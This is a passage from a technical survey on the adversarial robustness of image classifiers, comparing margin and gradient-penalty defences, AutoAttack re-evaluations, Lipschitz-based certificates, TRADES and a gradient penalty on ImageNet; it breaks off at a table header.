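Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 networks without random components and found lower robust accuracy than originally reported for all but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 points for eight. The table shows the CIFAR-10 networks most relevant to margins and gradients, with two forms of adversarial training for comparison. The perturbation budget was 8/255, except for TRADES, where it was slightly smaller, at 0.031.

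| Defence | Clean accuracy | Claimed robust accuracy | APGD on cross-entropy | Full AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity regularisation | 86.3% | 52.8% | 55.7% | 52.8% |
| CURE, ResNet-18 | 80.4% | 36.3% | 36.7% | 33.7% |
| CURE, wider network | 83.1% | 41.4% | 41.7% | 38.5% |
| MMA | 84.4% | 47.2% | 50.1% | 41.4% |
| Bilateral, version 1 | 92.8% | 58.6% | 59.1% | 29.4% |
| Bilateral, version 2 | 92.8% | 66.9% | 69.6% | 26.9% |
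| Jacobian adversarially regularised network | 93.8% | 15.5% | 2.1% | 0.3% |
| Standard adversarial training | 87.1% | 47.0% | 44.8% | 44.0% |
| TRADES | 84.9% | 56.4% | 55.3% | 53.1% |

Every defence's result fell except that of local linearity regularisation. The strongest attack Qin and colleagues had tried on it used 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes far more computation than AutoAttack. CURE's result fell about as much as that of standard adversarial training, so its original tests were reasonably accurate.

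MMA lost more accuracy, 5.7 points on CIFAR-10, but it lost less in other settings. Accuracy fell only from 66.2% to 66.1% for an ℓ2 network at a budget of 0.5, and from 92.6% to 91.4% on MNIST at a budget of 0.3. The 5.7-point loss fits Ding and colleagues' own finding that white-box PGD missed some adversarial examples for their ℓ∞ networks.

The gap between the last two columns is the most useful warning sign. It is less than 1 point for standard adversarial training, about 3 for CURE and local linearity regularisation, 9 for MMA, and 30 and 43 for the two bilateral networks. Three other variants of adversarial training, all with clean accuracy of about 90% or more, had gaps of 22 to 35 points and lost 23 to 32 points of their claimed robustness. Brooks and colleagues' strengthened large-margin loss later showed the same pattern.

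By contrast, APGD on cross-entropy was enough to break the Jacobian network. Its claimed robust accuracy of 15.5% probably came from a weaker attack, although Croce and Hein had to retrain the network from its published code, which may explain some of the difference. FAB and Square Attack left it with 58.1% and 71.4% accuracy, so either alone would have made it look robust.

CURE and local linearity regularisation both flatten the loss, and neither collapsed, so a flatter loss did not by itself cause a collapse. Both compare the loss or its gradient at points some distance apart, which may leave less room for the loss to rise undetected. The re-tests included no network trained only with a penalty on the gradient at the image, so they do not show whether Finlay and Oberman's results would hold up.

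### Why bilateral adversarial training looked robust

Wang and Zhang wanted small gradients without computing the second derivatives that a gradient penalty requires. Their method changes both the image and its label during training. It moves the image one step from a random starting point towards the wrong class with the highest predicted probability. It then lowers the label's target for the true class and divides the difference among the wrong classes, giving the most to those with the lowest predicted probability.

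A setting β keeps the true class's target at least β times as large as any other. If all the wrong classes are equally likely, this is ordinary label smoothing. With β = 9 and ten classes, the true class then gets a target of 0.5 and each wrong class gets 0.056.

In Wang and Zhang's own tests, accuracy for version 2 in the table fell from 66.9% under twenty-step PGD to 61.4% under 1,000 steps, and to 59.3% when the 1,000-step attack used the logit margin instead of cross-entropy. Against a related network, adversarial examples transferred from a second network of the same kind were less effective than white-box attacks. Wang and Zhang concluded that their networks did not suffer from gradient masking, but AutoAttack reduced version 2's accuracy to 26.9%.

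The changed labels may explain the failure. They push the probabilities of the wrong classes closer together, leaving a cross-entropy attack with several almost equally likely wrong classes, as in the linear example. AutoAttack's ratio improves when one wrong class rises above the others. Even the untargeted version of this ratio reduced accuracy to 36.6%, and targeting each class reduced it to 29.7%. Neither Wang and Zhang nor Croce and Hein tested this explanation directly.

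### The re-test of GAIRAT

GAIRAT gives larger weights to training images for which PGD needs fewer steps to cause a misclassification. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* describes a PGD attack that multiplies the logits by a constant before computing the loss. This attack lowered GAIRAT's accuracy from 55% to 44%. The re-test did not use AutoAttack.

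Scaling up the logits gives the strongest rival class more weight in the cross-entropy loss. In the linear example, doubling the logits moves the point of highest cross-entropy from (0, −0.2) to about (0.48, −0.36), where the classifier is wrong. Extra PGD steps are less effective when an attack fails because cross-entropy is highest at a correctly classified point. In the GAIRAT developers' tests, accuracy was 53.8% under twenty-step PGD and still 50.3% under 200 steps split between five random starts.

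The code page for *Geometry-aware Instance-reweighted Adversarial Training* (GAIRAT) does not mention the re-test. It reports 59.6% accuracy under AutoAttack for a network trained with 500,000 extra images. An earlier method that used the same extra images without GAIRAT's weights scored 59.5% against very slightly larger perturbations, so the result gives little evidence that the weights help.

Two of GAIRAT's developers later helped to document the weakness in *Local Reweighting for Adversarial Training* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021). The paper reports that GAIRAT gave about four fifths of the CIFAR-10 training images weights below 0.2. It also reports that the 10,000 images most vulnerable to PGD differed from the 10,000 most vulnerable to the Carlini–Wagner attack, which uses the gap between class scores. An image that seems safe under one attack may therefore still need attention in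 training.

Their alternative, locally reweighted adversarial training (LRAT), gives every image a minimum total weight. If an attacked version of an image gets less weight, the clean version gets more. The table shows their results for an 18-layer residual network.

| Training | Clean | PGD | Carlini–Wagner | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 82.9% | 51.2% | 49.7% | 48.6% |
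| GAIRAT | 81.0% | 56.3% | 45.8% | 32.6% |
| LRAT | 82.8% | 53.0% | 50.5% | 48.6% |

GAIRAT was the most robust defence against PGD, the attack it uses to weight training examples, but by far the least robust against AutoAttack. LRAT removed this weakness but was no more robust than standard adversarial training under AutoAttack.

### Faster and stronger attacks since AutoAttack

Later attacks have mostly tried to match AutoAttack with less computation, or to strengthen a single attack. Robey's thesis includes Best Targeted Attack (BETA), which applies the remedy from the linear example by attacking each wrong class separately and keeping the change that gives a wrong class the largest lead over the correct one. On leading CIFAR-10 defences, BETA gave about the same robust accuracy as AutoAttack and was on average 5.1 times faster.

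*Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation with Stronger Individual Attacks* (Xie, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Probability Margin Attack. The attack lowers the probabilistic margin, which is the gap between the true class's probability and the highest probability of any other class. Wang, Liu and colleagues had used this margin to weight training images. The attack first works on the two probabilities separately, then starts from the result to attack their difference.

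Xie and colleagues report that their probability margin attack outperforms the best earlier individual attacks. This is a weaker claim than outperforming AutoAttack, which combines four attacks. They also built two combined attacks that balance strength against computing time, and tested adversarially trained ImageNet networks on a new collection of a million images. Their results differed between individual and combined attacks, and between small and million-image tests. The probability margin still depends on the scale of the logits, so the attack could have almost no gradient to follow on a very confident network.

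### Two recent gradient-based defences

*DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) adds a penalty that makes the loss gradient point in the same direction as the image, and applies the same idea to the network's early layers. If the two directions match exactly, a small change at right angles to the image does not alter the loss to first order. The paper argues that changes along the image mostly rescale its existing features and do little harm. But the largest first-order rise in the loss depends on the gradient's size, which the penalty does not control. The alignment also carried over poorly to new images, averaging 0.94 in the first layer on training images but 0.54 on test images.

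*Neural Uncertainty Principle* (Zhang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) takes almost the opposite approach with conjugate masking, which aims to reduce the alignment between the image and its gradient. During training, the method selects images that the network misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, finds the pixels that contribute most to the alignment and replaces them with random values. A second version also penalises the spread of the logits.

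Both groups reported high accuracy under PGD, but neither defence kept that accuracy under a wider set of attacks. Conjugate masking was tested on an 18-layer residual network with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Lin and colleagues tested DeepDefense on a smaller convolutional network and did not give their attack settings with the results, so the rows below are not directly comparable. The fourth column shows accuracy under targeted APGD for DeepDefense and under untargeted APGD on the logit ratio for conjugate masking.

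| Defence | PGD | APGD | Targeted or ratio-based APGD | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDefense | 74.6% | 57.8% | 19.4% | 57.3% |
| Adversarial training, same study | 24.6% | 42.5% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| Conjugate masking | 77.6% | 77.0% | 1.3% | not tested |
| Conjugate masking with logit penalty | 62.7% | 36.9% | 43.3% | not tested |
| TRADES, same study | 44.1% | 43.9% | 42.3% | not tested |

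DeepDefense beat adversarial training in three columns but did worse under targeted APGD. This weakness did not show up under the gradient-free Square Attack. Lin and colleagues also report 86.5% under AutoAttack, but the same test gave 86.3% for a network with no defence. AutoAttack includes APGD, which reduced that undefended network to 0.1%, so the AutoAttack figures cannot be right.

The network's robust accuracy is at most 1.3%, because an image either has an adversarial example within the budget or does not, whichever loss the attacker uses to look for it. Accuracy was 77.0% under the cross-entropy attack because that attack missed adversarial examples that exist. Zhang and colleagues instead interpret the difference between the two figures as robustness that depends on the attacker's objective.

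The logit penalty helped on this network, but accuracy under the strongest attack was still at most 36.9%, compared with 42.3% for TRADES. PGD and APGD results differed by 26 points on this network, even though both attacks maximised cross-entropy. On a small vision transformer, every version of conjugate masking fell to 15% accuracy or less under the attack that worked best against it. Zhang and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack, and they present the method as a test of their theory, not as a finished defence.

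## Can a margin or a gradient bound guarantee robustness?

Attacks cannot prove that a defence is robust, because a defence that withstands every known attack may still fail against a better one. A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated budget alters the network's prediction for a given input. A bound on the gradient can provide this proof, but only if it holds at every input within that budget, not just at the original one.

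A successful attack puts an upper limit on an image's margin, and a certificate puts a lower limit on it. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and that have a certificate covering the whole budget. True robust accuracy lies between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack.

The tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) points out that a certificate proves that a prediction is stable, but not that it is correct. It also distinguishes robustness from certifiability. A network may resist every attack even if there is no way to prove it, while a linear classifier always has an exact certificate, though the certified radius may be tiny.

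### The basic bound

Let m(x) be the logit margin at an image x, and let K be its Lipschitz constant in the ℓ2 norm. A change δ can lower the logit margin by at most K times its length:

m(x + δ) ≥ m(x) − K‖δ‖₂.

The prediction cannot change while the right-hand side is positive, so the certified distance is m(x)/K. If the logit margin is 2 and K is 4, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the prediction. Rescaling the logits multiplies both m(x) and K by the same factor, so the certified distance stays the same.

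Often the known constant, L, applies to the whole list of logits rather than to the logit margin. An attacker can lower the true class's logit and raise a rival's at the same time. If the list moves a total distance of L‖δ‖₂, the gap closes fastest when both logits move by L‖δ‖₂/√2, which reduces it by √2 L‖δ‖₂. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved in *Lipschitz-Margin Training* that the certified distance is then m(x)/(√2 L). With L = 4, the certified distance falls from 0.5 to 0.35. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) covers the bound for general ℓp norms.

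### Why the gradient at the image certifies nothing

The slope can be much steeper a short distance from the image, which is why the linearised margin can far exceed the true one. Checking more images does not solve the problem, because the Lipschitz constant depends on the slope across the whole input space. Finlay and colleagues warned that even the largest gradient on the training data can grossly underestimate this constant. Therefore, neither a small gradient penalty, a small Jacobian at the training images, nor a large linearised margin guarantees robustness by itself.

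A safe alternative is to limit each layer's Lipschitz constant separately. This constant is the spectral norm for a linear layer and 1 for a ReLU. The network's constant is at most the product of the layers' constants. If ten linear layers each have norm 2, the product is 1,024, so a logit margin of 2 certifies a distance of only about 0.002, even without the factor √2.

The product of the layers' norms is a valid bound but usually far too large, because it is calculated as if every layer stretched most in the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles the first of two values and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Together they leave every input unchanged, so their true constant is 1, but the product of their norms is 4. Finlay and colleagues add that the product doesn't account for the activation functions, and that the resulting gap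 between the product and the true constant can grow exponentially with depth.

Tsuzuku and colleagues measured this gap on a small convolutional network with ordinary training. Their bound on the Lipschitz constant was about 40 times the largest slope they could find. The median certified distance was 0.012, while DeepFool typically needed a change of length 0.97 to fool the network.

### Hein and Andriushchenko's local bound

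An ideal classifier would be nearly flat across each class and change sharply between classes. Its global Lipschitz constant would be large because of those sharp changes, even for images far from them. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, therefore limited the slope only within a distance R of the image. For a correctly classified image, their certified distance is

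max over R of min( R, min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / S_j(R) ),

where S_j(R) is the largest dual norm of ∇ₓf_y − ∇ₓf_j within that distance. This is the linearised margin with the slope at the image replaced by the steepest slope nearby. The outer minimum is there because the slope limit holds only up to R.

Suppose there is one rival class and the logit margin at the image is 2. The margin's steepest slope within distance R of the image is 2 + 4R, and its slope reaches a maximum of 40 far from the image. A global bound uses the maximum slope, so it certifies a distance of 2/40 = 0.05. The local bound is best at R = 0.5, where the steepest slope is 4 and the certified distance is 2/4 = 0.5.

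Finding a valid bound on S_j(R) is difficult. Hein and Andriushchenko derived one for kernel methods, which compare an input with the training examples, and for networks with one hidden layer. With more layers, the computation grows rapidly. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the local certificates were on average about 1.4 to 8 times as large as global ones, depending on the training method.

To enlarge the certificates, they added the cross-Lipschitz penalty to the training loss. With C for the number of classes, it averages

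(1/C²) Σ_j Σ_k ‖∇ₓf_j(x) − ∇ₓf_k(x)‖₂²

over the training images. Adding the same function to every logit leaves the penalty unchanged, as it does the predictions. But the penalty acts only at the training images, so the proof comes from the local bound computed afterwards.

On MNIST, the penalty gave larger certificates than weight decay or dropout, with similar or better clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was good but the certificates were not clearly better. In a 32-layer residual network, the penalty doubled or tripled the size of the changes needed to fool the network and slightly lowered clean accuracy. Training took ten times as long, and the local bound could not certify a network that deep.

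### Parseval networks

If every layer has a constant of at most 1, the product cannot grow with depth. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, pursued this by keeping the rows of each weight matrix W close to perpendicular and of length 1. After each ordinary update, their method applies a correction:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The correction changes each singular value s, the factor by which the matrix stretches one direction, to (1 + β)s − βs³. With β = 0.1, for example, 2 becomes 1.4 and 1 stays the same. Convolutional layers need an extra rescaling. A residual network adds the outputs of two paths, but a Parseval network takes their weighted average because adding them could double the Lipschitz constant.

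Cisse and colleagues reported no certified distances for their Parseval networks. Their constraint was approximate, and only weight decay limited the final layer. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 95.6% to 96.3%. Under a moderate FGSM attack, accuracy rose from 76.6% to 81.8%, but an adversarially trained network of ordinary design reached 86.8%. At the largest attack size, the Parseval network scored 69.1% and the adversarially trained one 84.9%.

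### Lipschitz-margin training

The certified distance depends on both the network's Lipschitz constant, L, and its logit margin, so Tsuzuku and colleagues trained for both. At each update, their method computes an upper estimate of L and adds √2 cL to every wrong class's logit before computing the loss, where c is the distance the user wants to certify. With c = 0.5 and L = 4, the true class's logit must exceed every other logit by more than 2.83. The network can meet this requirement by enlarging the margin or lowering L, but scaling up all the logits raises the required margin by the same factor.

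Estimating L takes about as much computation as adding one image to each batch. On the small network, the median certified distance rose from 0.012 to 1.02, slightly more than the distance DeepFool had needed to fool the ordinary network. The bound on the Lipschitz constant tightened from 40 times the largest slope found to 1.42 times.

The table compares 16-layer wide residual networks on SVHN under the Carlini–Wagner attack, at three ℓ2 budgets.

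| Training | Clean | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

Under this attack, the Parseval network was slightly less robust than the one with weight decay, although it had the advantage under FGSM. Tsuzuku and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation, which rescales signals between layers, cancelled the constraint on the weights. Their own method includes batch normalisation in the bound.

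Lipschitz-margin training reduced clean accuracy by about 2 points, but the median certified distance was only 0.029. A modified network raised this median to more than 0.08, while clean accuracy fell to 86%. The attack failed on most images even at distances several times larger than the method could certify for them.

### Enlarging the linear regions

In a ReLU network, the linear formula for the margin is exact if the nearest decision boundary lies inside the image's own linear piece. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, turned this into a certificate. They compute two distances:

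- d_B, the distance to the edge of the piece, where the first ReLU unit would switch on or off
- d_D, the linearised margin

If d_D is no larger than d_B, it is the exact margin. Otherwise the boundary must lie outside the piece, and d_B is a certified distance. Ordinary training produces very small pieces, so Croce and colleagues added a penalty that enlarges both distances:

max(0, 1 − d_B/γ_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/γ_D),

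where γ_B and γ_D are target distances. An image with d_B = 0.1 and d_D = 0.3 contributes 0.5 when both targets are 0.2, all of it from the edge of the piece. In practice, the penalty starts with many of the nearest edges and gradually narrows to the closest ones.

The second term is close to Elsayed and colleagues' large-margin loss. On an MNIST network with one hidden layer, using only this term, which penalises d_D, gave an average certified distance of 0.35, compared with 0.69 for the full penalty. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed an average change of 1.69 in both cases, so adding the first term increased the certified distance without making the network harder to attack.

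Larger pieces also help other certification methods, because fewer ReLU units can switch within the budget. Croce and colleagues combined two such methods to certify convolutional networks against ℓ∞ changes. The table includes Kolter and Wong's certified training, which minimises an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Each cell gives clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and certified accuracy.

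| Training | MNIST, budget 0.1 | CIFAR-10, budget 2/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.1%, 26.0%, 0% | 75.4%, 9.0%, 0% |
| Adversarial training | 99.2%, 97.0%, 0% | 73.0%, 47.5%, 11.5% |
| Kolter and Wong | 98.7%, 95.6%, 95.6% | 61.1%, 53.4%, 52.0% |
| Linear-region penalty | 98.4%, 94.0%, 94.0% | 65.4%, 42.5%, 39.0% |
| Penalty and adversarial training | 98.8%, 96.4%, 96.4% | 64.6%, 52.1%, 45.8% |

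The adversarially trained MNIST network resisted attacks on 97% of images, yet the methods could not certify any of them. A failed proof does not show that an image is vulnerable. Certified training lowered clean accuracy by less than a point on MNIST, but by 10 to 14 points on CIFAR-10, even at this small budget.

Exact margins can also be used to check how closely attacks estimate them. In a small network for classifying traffic signs, the penalty let Croce and colleagues compute the exact ℓ2 margin of almost every test image. For 18.5% of the images, the change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack was at least 10% larger than the exact margin, and the largest excess was 235%. An attack that works well on average can therefore badly overestimate the margins of particular images.

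### Certified accuracy in 2026

Certification now takes three main forms. Verification programs analyse a trained network, but exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, so it can become impractical as networks grow. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a majority vote, which gives a guarantee that holds with high probability but needs hundreds or thousands of forward passes. Networks designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 give a deterministic guarantee from a single pass.

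For these 1-Lipschitz networks, a gradient that is too small weakens the certificate. If a two-class score is 1 and falls with a slope of 0.5 all the way to the boundary, the true distance is 2 but the certificate is only 1. Brau and colleagues explain that the certificate equals the margin when the score matches the distance to the boundary, which requires a slope of exactly 1.

Orthogonal weight matrices make the product of layer norms a much tighter bound because they preserve the length of every signal. Enforcing orthogonality used to take so much computation that most certified networks had at most 32 million parameters, and they often failed to fit even their training data. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) made each weight update a small rotation, so the matrices stay almost exactly orthogonal, and corrected the remaining error once per epoch. It also replaced convolutions with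 shifts of the image features, which preserve length.

This let them train networks with one to two billion parameters. They report the best clean and certified accuracy among such methods on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. On ImageNet, certified accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 1 was up to 8 points higher than for earlier Lipschitz networks, and it kept improving as the networks grew.

These budgets are small by the standards of ℓ∞ attacks. In a 224 × 224 colour image, an ℓ2 certificate of 1 is guaranteed to cover ℓ∞ changes only up to about 0.7/255. On CIFAR-10, covering an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 would take an ℓ2 certificate of 1.74.

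Certified accuracy can also be far below accuracy under attack at the same ℓ2 budget. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu et al., 2026) tested SortNet, a 1-Lipschitz network from 2022, on CIFAR-10. Its certificates reached a radius of 0.1 for 78% of clean images, 0.3 for 41% and 0.5 for only 14%. MMA and IMA networks kept about 64% and 65% accuracy under AutoAttack at 0.5, but without a guarantee. SortNet is not the strongest certified network, so the gap is probably smaller for newer ones.

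### Using the bound to detect attacks

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues used the same bound to reject adversarial examples instead of classifying them correctly. If a change of length at most ε alters the prediction, the straight path from the clean image to the changed one crosses a decision boundary, so the changed image is within ε of that boundary. Its logit margin therefore cannot exceed √2 Lε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin at or below this limit catches every successful attack of length at most ε. With L = 1 and ε = 0.3, the limit is 0.42.

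The detector also raises false alarms, because many clean images have small logit margins too. On SortNet, it rejected 10.5% of clean images at a budget of 0.1, 58.5% at 0.5 and 95% at 1. Zhang and colleagues report that this is better than rejecting images whose certified distance is below the budget, which gave 86% false alarms at 0.5. However, the two rules are algebraically the same when the detector does not know the original image's logit margin, so the improvement must come from some other difference in how the rules were applied in the tests.

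No useful global bound is available for ordinary networks, so the detector estimates the slope by attacking each input and measuring how much the logit margin falls. On a CIFAR-10 network, the simpler of two versions caught every adversarial example tested, with false-alarm rates of 29.5% at a budget of 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5. Adversarial training lowered the false-alarm rate at 0.5 to 29.8%, and the detector still caught 98.4% of attacks, so larger margins help detection as well as classification.

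The guarantee is weaker here because the estimated slope may be too small. Zhang and colleagues could certify between 63% and 83% of the CIFAR-10 detections, but checking the condition requires the original clean image, which a deployed detector does not have. When they designed an attack to maximise the wrong class's logit margin, the detector still caught every CIFAR-10 example, but the certified share fell to between 3% and 24%. Estimating the slope from several attacks raised the certified share to at least 96.5%, but required more computation and caused slightly more false alarms. On ImageNet, up to 2.8% of attempted attacks fooled the classifier and escaped detection. The attack did not directly try to lower the detector's slope estimate, so one that did might do better.

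## How do these defences compare with adversarial training today?

Adversarial training still gives higher robust accuracy under AutoAttack than gradient penalties do. In the best recent test of a penalty, from 2024, a network trained with one on ImageNet came within 4.5 points of an adversarially trained network. It had slightly higher clean accuracy and needed about 60% as much computation per batch. No other group appears to have repeated the experiment. The leading networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, all rely on adversarial training.

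### TRADES and the two kinds of error

Standard adversarial training is not the only rival to these defences. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced TRADES, which has become at least as common a baseline. They began with the robust error, which is the share of images that are misclassified or that an attacker can get misclassified, and split it in two:

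robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the share of images that the network misclassifies without an attack. The boundary error is the share that it classifies correctly but with a margin no larger than the budget. The robust error is the sum of the two. If a network misclassifies 10 of 100 images and classifies another 30 correctly but with margins below the budget, the natural error is 10%, the boundary error is 30% and the robust error is 40%.

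Standard adversarial training lowers a single loss that covers both kinds of error. TRADES has a separate term for each:

L(x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(p(x), p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the list of class probabilities the network gives for x, and β is a weight. D is the cross-entropy between the two lists, which is lowest when they are the same.

Suppose a two-class model gives the true class a probability of 0.9 for one image and 0.3 for another, and that after an attack the probability is 0.3 for both. Standard adversarial training gives both images a loss of 1.20. In TRADES, the first term is only 0.11 for the first image, but D is 0.79 above its minimum. For the second image, the first term is 1.20 and D is at its minimum. TRADES therefore mainly penalises instability on the first image and inaccuracy on the second.

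The training attack maximises D instead of the ordinary loss. D is at its minimum when the two images are identical, so its gradient there is zero. TRADES therefore adds tiny random noise before the first PGD step. The second term does not use the true label, so TRADES can also learn from unlabelled images.

Zhang and colleagues proved that, for two classes, a loss of this form gives an upper bound on how far the robust error exceeds the lowest possible natural error. In a test on handwritten ones and threes, the bound was less than one percentage point too high. The extension to more classes is a heuristic.

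The weight β sets the trade-off between the two errors. The table gives results under PGD for an 18-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031 and for a small network on MNIST with a budget of 0.1.

| β | CIFAR-10: clean | CIFAR-10: robust | MNIST: clean | MNIST: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% | 99.4% | 91.1% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% | 99.3% | 94.8% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% | 99.2% | 95.7% |

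On MNIST, robustness improved with almost no loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising β from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by 5.9 points and reduced clean accuracy by 5.3 points.

### Is TRADES a margin method?

Some researchers count TRADES as a margin method because the boundary error depends directly on the margin. Zhang and colleagues write that the second term of its loss pushes the decision boundary away from the data. Their entry also beat the runner-up by 11% to win a 2018 competition that ranked defences by the average ℓ2 change needed to fool them, which estimates the average margin.

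However, TRADES does not measure the distance to the boundary, and it uses the same perturbation budget for every image. Its second term can also fall without any change in the margin. Scaling down the logits brings the clean and attacked probabilities closer together but does not move the boundary, although the first term discourages this. TRADES is therefore better described as adversarial training with a stability penalty.

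Zhang and colleagues also compared TRADES with Ross and Doshi-Velez's gradient penalty. The CIFAR-10 network trained with the penalty had 95.3% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under PGD. An ordinary network in the same study also had 95.3% clean accuracy, so the penalty was probably too weak to have much effect. Finlay and Oberman's penalised networks did much better at a similar budget.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

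Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba, in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, gave the gradient penalty a stronger test. They trained a Swin-B network, a medium-sized vision transformer, on ImageNet. Training used only natural images, with no attacks, and minimised

0.8 L(x, y) + 1.2 (ε/σ) ‖∇ₓL(x, y)‖₁,

where ε is 4/255 and σ is 0.225, the number by which the program divides pixel values before they enter the network. Apart from the two weights, this is the first-order estimate of the worst-case loss under an ℓ∞ attack. The penalty has 1.5 times the weight of the ordinary loss, so the formula corresponds to a budget of 6/255.

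The baseline was adversarial training with three PGD steps at 4/255, using a recipe that held the ImageNet record at the time. Both networks started from the same kind of ordinary pretrained network. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack at three perturbation budgets.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Gradient penalty | 77.8% | 72.0% | 66.2% | 51.6% |
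| Adversarial training | 77.2% | 72.5% | 67.4% | 56.1% |

The gradient penalty achieved 92% of the robust accuracy of adversarial training at a perturbation budget of 4/255, and almost the same robust accuracy at 1/255. Adversarial training with a smaller budget might have done better at 1/255 and 2/255. Raising the penalty's weight from 1.2 to 1.4 increased robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.5% but reduced clean accuracy by about 1.5 points.

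The gap widened at larger budgets, as expected from the first-order argument, but it stayed below 10 points under 100-step PGD at every budget up to 32/255. At clean images, the two robust networks had similar curvature and the same average gradient length, 0.31, compared with 28.7 for the ordinary network. But the gradient and curvature grew faster along the direction of an attack in the penalised network, which probably explains much of the remaining gap.

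Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried applying the penalty to images with random noise, which raised robust accuracy by only 0.4 points. They then applied it to attacked images, starting from the adversarially trained network. This gave a robust accuracy of 56.5%, compared with 56.1% for adversarial training alone, and lowered clean accuracy by 0.6 points. The penalty added little to a network that adversarial training had already made robust.

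A separate experiment changed the direction of the gradients without penalising their size. In robust networks, the input gradients are largest around the edges of objects, while in ordinary networks they are largest in flat regions. Training a network to align the gradient of a likely class's logit with the edges in the image gave 76.8% clean accuracy and 35.0% robust accuracy. Edge-aligned gradients therefore seem to contribute to robustness, but much less than small gradients do.

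### Why did the penalty work this time?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute the result mainly to smooth activation functions. The slope of a ReLU jumps from 0 to 1 when its input becomes positive. Modern transformers use smooth alternatives such as GELU. The slope of SiLU, a similar function, rises gradually from 0.07 at an input of −1 to 0.5 at 0 and 0.93 at 1.

Double backpropagation differentiates the input gradient, but in a ReLU network the exact derivatives don't account for the jumps in slope when units switch on or off. An update meant to reduce the input gradient may therefore switch some units and change the gradient unpredictably.

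To test this explanation, they took a pretrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and replaced its ReLUs. They fine-tuned each version briefly, then trained it with either the penalty or adversarial training. Each table cell gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

| Activation function | Gradient penalty | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.9%, 6.8% | 59.5%, 31.6% |
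| GELU | 60.3%, 30.0% | 59.3%, 32.6% |
| SiLU | 61.8%, 30.6% | 60.6%, 33.4% |

Replacing ReLU with GELU raised robust accuracy by 23 points with the penalty but by only 1 point with adversarial training. Since the rest of the recipe stayed the same, this is strong evidence that smoothness matters for the penalty. *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness* (2026) continues research on the shape of activation functions.

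Smoothness is only part of the explanation. The penalty also needed both an optimiser that adapts its step sizes and a very low initial learning rate, or training collapsed even in smooth networks. Earlier studies may have failed partly for this reason. Network design matters too, as both methods were over 20 points more robust on the transformer than on the smooth ResNet-50.

Finlay and Oberman had some success at a smaller scale by computing their penalty with finite differences, which can capture a jump in slope. This may have made the penalty less dependent on smooth activation functions, but neither study tested this.

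### How reliable is the result?

Gradient masking is an obvious concern with a method that shrinks gradients. The checks that Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran are reassuring:

- Accuracy was about 54% under 100-step PGD and 51.6% under AutoAttack. The failed defences in the previous section had much larger gaps between a cross-entropy attack and AutoAttack.
- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient attacks increased their success by only 0.02 points, and adding two more attacks increased it by 0.08 points.
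- Adversarial examples made against the adversarially trained network left accuracy at 63.6%, so they were less effective than direct attacks.
- Accuracy fell smoothly towards zero as the budget grew.

All these checks used existing attacks. An adaptive attack, designed to exploit the weaknesses of one defence, could still find more adversarial examples. No outside group appears to have published such an attack on this method or a replication of the ImageNet experiment.

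The study's only other dataset was CIFAR-10, on which the team trained an 18-layer residual network at 8/255. The penalty gave 77.7% clean accuracy and 39.6% under AutoAttack, while adversarial training gave 69.8% and 42.1%. The small gap in robustness is less impressive than it looks because the adversarial training baseline was weak. Gao and colleagues' standard adversarial training reached 82.9% clean accuracy and 48.6% under AutoAttack with a network of similar size.

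### What does each method cost?

One way to compare the computation these defences need is to count forward and backward passes through the network. Ordinary training needs one of each per batch. Each PGD step adds one more of each, so three-step adversarial training needs eight passes in total. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues counted five for the gradient penalty, and their measured times for the Swin-B network agree closely with these counts.

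| Training | Passes per batch | Seconds per batch | Time relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
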